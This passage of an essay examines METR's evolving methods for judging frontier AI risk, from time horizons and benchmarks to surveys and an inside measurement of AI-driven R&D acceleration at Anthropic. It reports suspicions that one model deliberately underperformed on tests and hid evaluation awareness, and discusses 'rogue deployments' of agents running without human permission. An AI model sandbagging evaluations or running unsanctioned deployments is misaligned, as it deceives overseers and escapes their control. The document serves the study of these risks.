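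Some invented probabilities illustrate how much each reason contributes. Suppose one new model in twenty is far above the trend, so before any tests the chance that Sol is such a model is 5%. Suppose also that a model on the trend has a 90% chance of getting the benchmark scores OpenAI reported, and a model far above it has a 20% chance. Given those scores, the chance that Sol is far above the trend falls to about 1%. If both kinds of model are equally likely to get those scores, perhaps because the benchmarks are saturated too, the chance stays at 5%.

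So the evidence about Sol itself came mostly from OpenAI. METR's summary doesn't name the benchmarks or give the scores, so readers can't check how well the benchmarks would have revealed a jump in capability. There is also some reason to worry that Sol deliberately underperformed, which could lower OpenAI's scores as well as METR's. METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, but Apollo Research found that it mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI warned in its safety document that this decrease could mean the model was hiding what it knew.

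#### The best case for METR's judgment

METR's reasoning is stronger as a comparison between models. The argument then doesn't depend on Sol's horizon, as long as the best existing models were not automating AI research and Sol was not far ahead of them. People had been using some of those models for months, which is better evidence of their limits than a test suite. Even rough benchmark scores might be enough to compare Sol with them, since errors that affect all models mostly cancel out.

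Full automation is also a very demanding threshold. Sol could have been noticeably better than METR thought and still unable to run a research programme without people. OpenAI also had some reason to report its scores accurately, because it planned to release Sol, and outsiders could then test it.

These points make METR's conclusion about Sol reasonable, but they don't make the method safe to use repeatedly. If each model only has to be close to the one before it, a series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model without any single step looking alarming. At some point, METR has to measure how close the best models are to being dangerous.

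### Fewer tasks, and longer ones

Before Sol, and even before Mythos Preview, METR had decided to broaden its evidence. In November 2025, it planned to assess whole AI companies regularly and combine the results into industry reports (METR, 2025). For the first report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so it no longer had to guess what they were from released models and an assumed 60-day head start.

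METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust, and it expected the deployments' robustness to increase substantially in the following months. A rogue deployment differs from rogue replication because the agents might still be using the company's own computers.

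METR drew on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on information from the companies about how they used AI. It also set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR developed with Epoch AI, the agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some MirrorCode projects that would take a person weeks.

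That is far beyond the 20-hour ceiling METR had set for OpenAI's models over much the same period. The result doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because recreating a program is the kind of work agents do best: they can keep comparing their version with the original until the two match. METR found that agents could complete projects lasting days or weeks where progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

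This assessment still uses human working time to describe how large a project is, but the agents were limited partly by weaknesses that METR's time horizon doesn't measure. This partly fills the gap in the November argument, where METR had to extrapolate from software tasks to fraud and evasion.

The companies couldn't veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to its conclusions.

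#### Five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR (2026) returned to testing a single model before its release. It had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. The second question is new, and testing the finished model is not enough to answer it.

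METR used five tasks for the capability tests. One, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. Another was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still focused on long, difficult tasks, but five are too few for it to fit a meaningful time horizon.

METR had already used the speedrun to test a different measure, the "expenditure horizon". It compares how much improvement people and an AI agent each achieve for a given sum, including the cost of computing. Agents are usually cheaper for small gains and people for large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the sum at which they are equally good value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results.

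Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would cut it by about 4%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

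An agent can't easily exhaust this test, since it can always try to make the training faster. The test also gives credit for partial progress, unlike METR's pass marks. But it is only one task, and METR considers its estimate of the human effort involved very uncertain. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and separately had a language model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about the same figure.

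### Asking people how much AI helps

Another way to judge whether AI is speeding up research is to ask the researchers. Anthropic relied partly on such a survey when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small, its questions were too imprecise, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

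METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. By then, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for the model. In this case, the horizon could still contribute to a low-risk judgment, but only alongside what people had seen the model do.

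The same month, separately from the Frontier Risk Report, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers on how much AI helped them (METR, 2026). The survey distinguished between speed and value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard ten times faster, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the researcher's work is not worth ten times as much.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Respondents thought the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

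These figures are far below ten, but METR doubts they are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and people in its earlier trial had overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

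The survey asks directly about something METR had been trying to infer from a time horizon. The answers are easier to interpret but may be wrong.

### Measuring the speed of progress from inside

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated AI research at Anthropic, with access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

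According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

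The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was therefore comparing rates of improvement and didn't need to decide how many hours of human work a score was worth, or at what horizon a model becomes dangerous.

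In polls, staff using the newest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that exceeds the tenfold speed-up in METR's threat model, but the company's measured progress had only doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence and pointed out that making individuals more productive doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Its old threshold of ten would mean very different things depending on whether METR applied it to individual productivity or to the company's progress.

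The finding also shows that judgments based on a trend can mislead. In September, Anthropic had assessed the effect of its newest models on the pace of its research as "in line with current trends", and said METR's tests were consistent with this. But the trend had become steeper. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration became clear once METR included the unreleased models. He adds that METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial.

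Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her own view, and METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The factor of two is open to doubt. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's judgment was no longer limited by its task suite, but it was harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

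### METR's later proposal and the new suite

METR now proposes that developers work with it on three questions: whether training might be hiding worse misalignment, whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating the growth of capabilities inside the company. Only the third is mainly about capability, and METR frames it as acceleration rather than a time horizon.

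This is a large change from November 2025, when METR argued that an AI system without certain capabilities would pose little risk whatever its aims, so METR could leave those aims mostly unexamined. That argument no longer works once a system may have those capabilities. In its evaluation of Sol, METR still treated capability as the more important limit on risk but already expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

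METR still uses the time horizon, however. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes a new version of the horizon chart, based on a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, a weakness the longest tasks in TH1.1 already had.

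METR also tested models' judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer suite can therefore measure longer horizons for work that a program can check, but it remains unclear how far the results apply to choosing what to research.

The same doubt applies to real software and research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique published alongside METR's update, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict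 METR's finding about Anthropic. Its models could be improving twice as fast on well-defined tasks while improving much less on the rest of a researcher's work.
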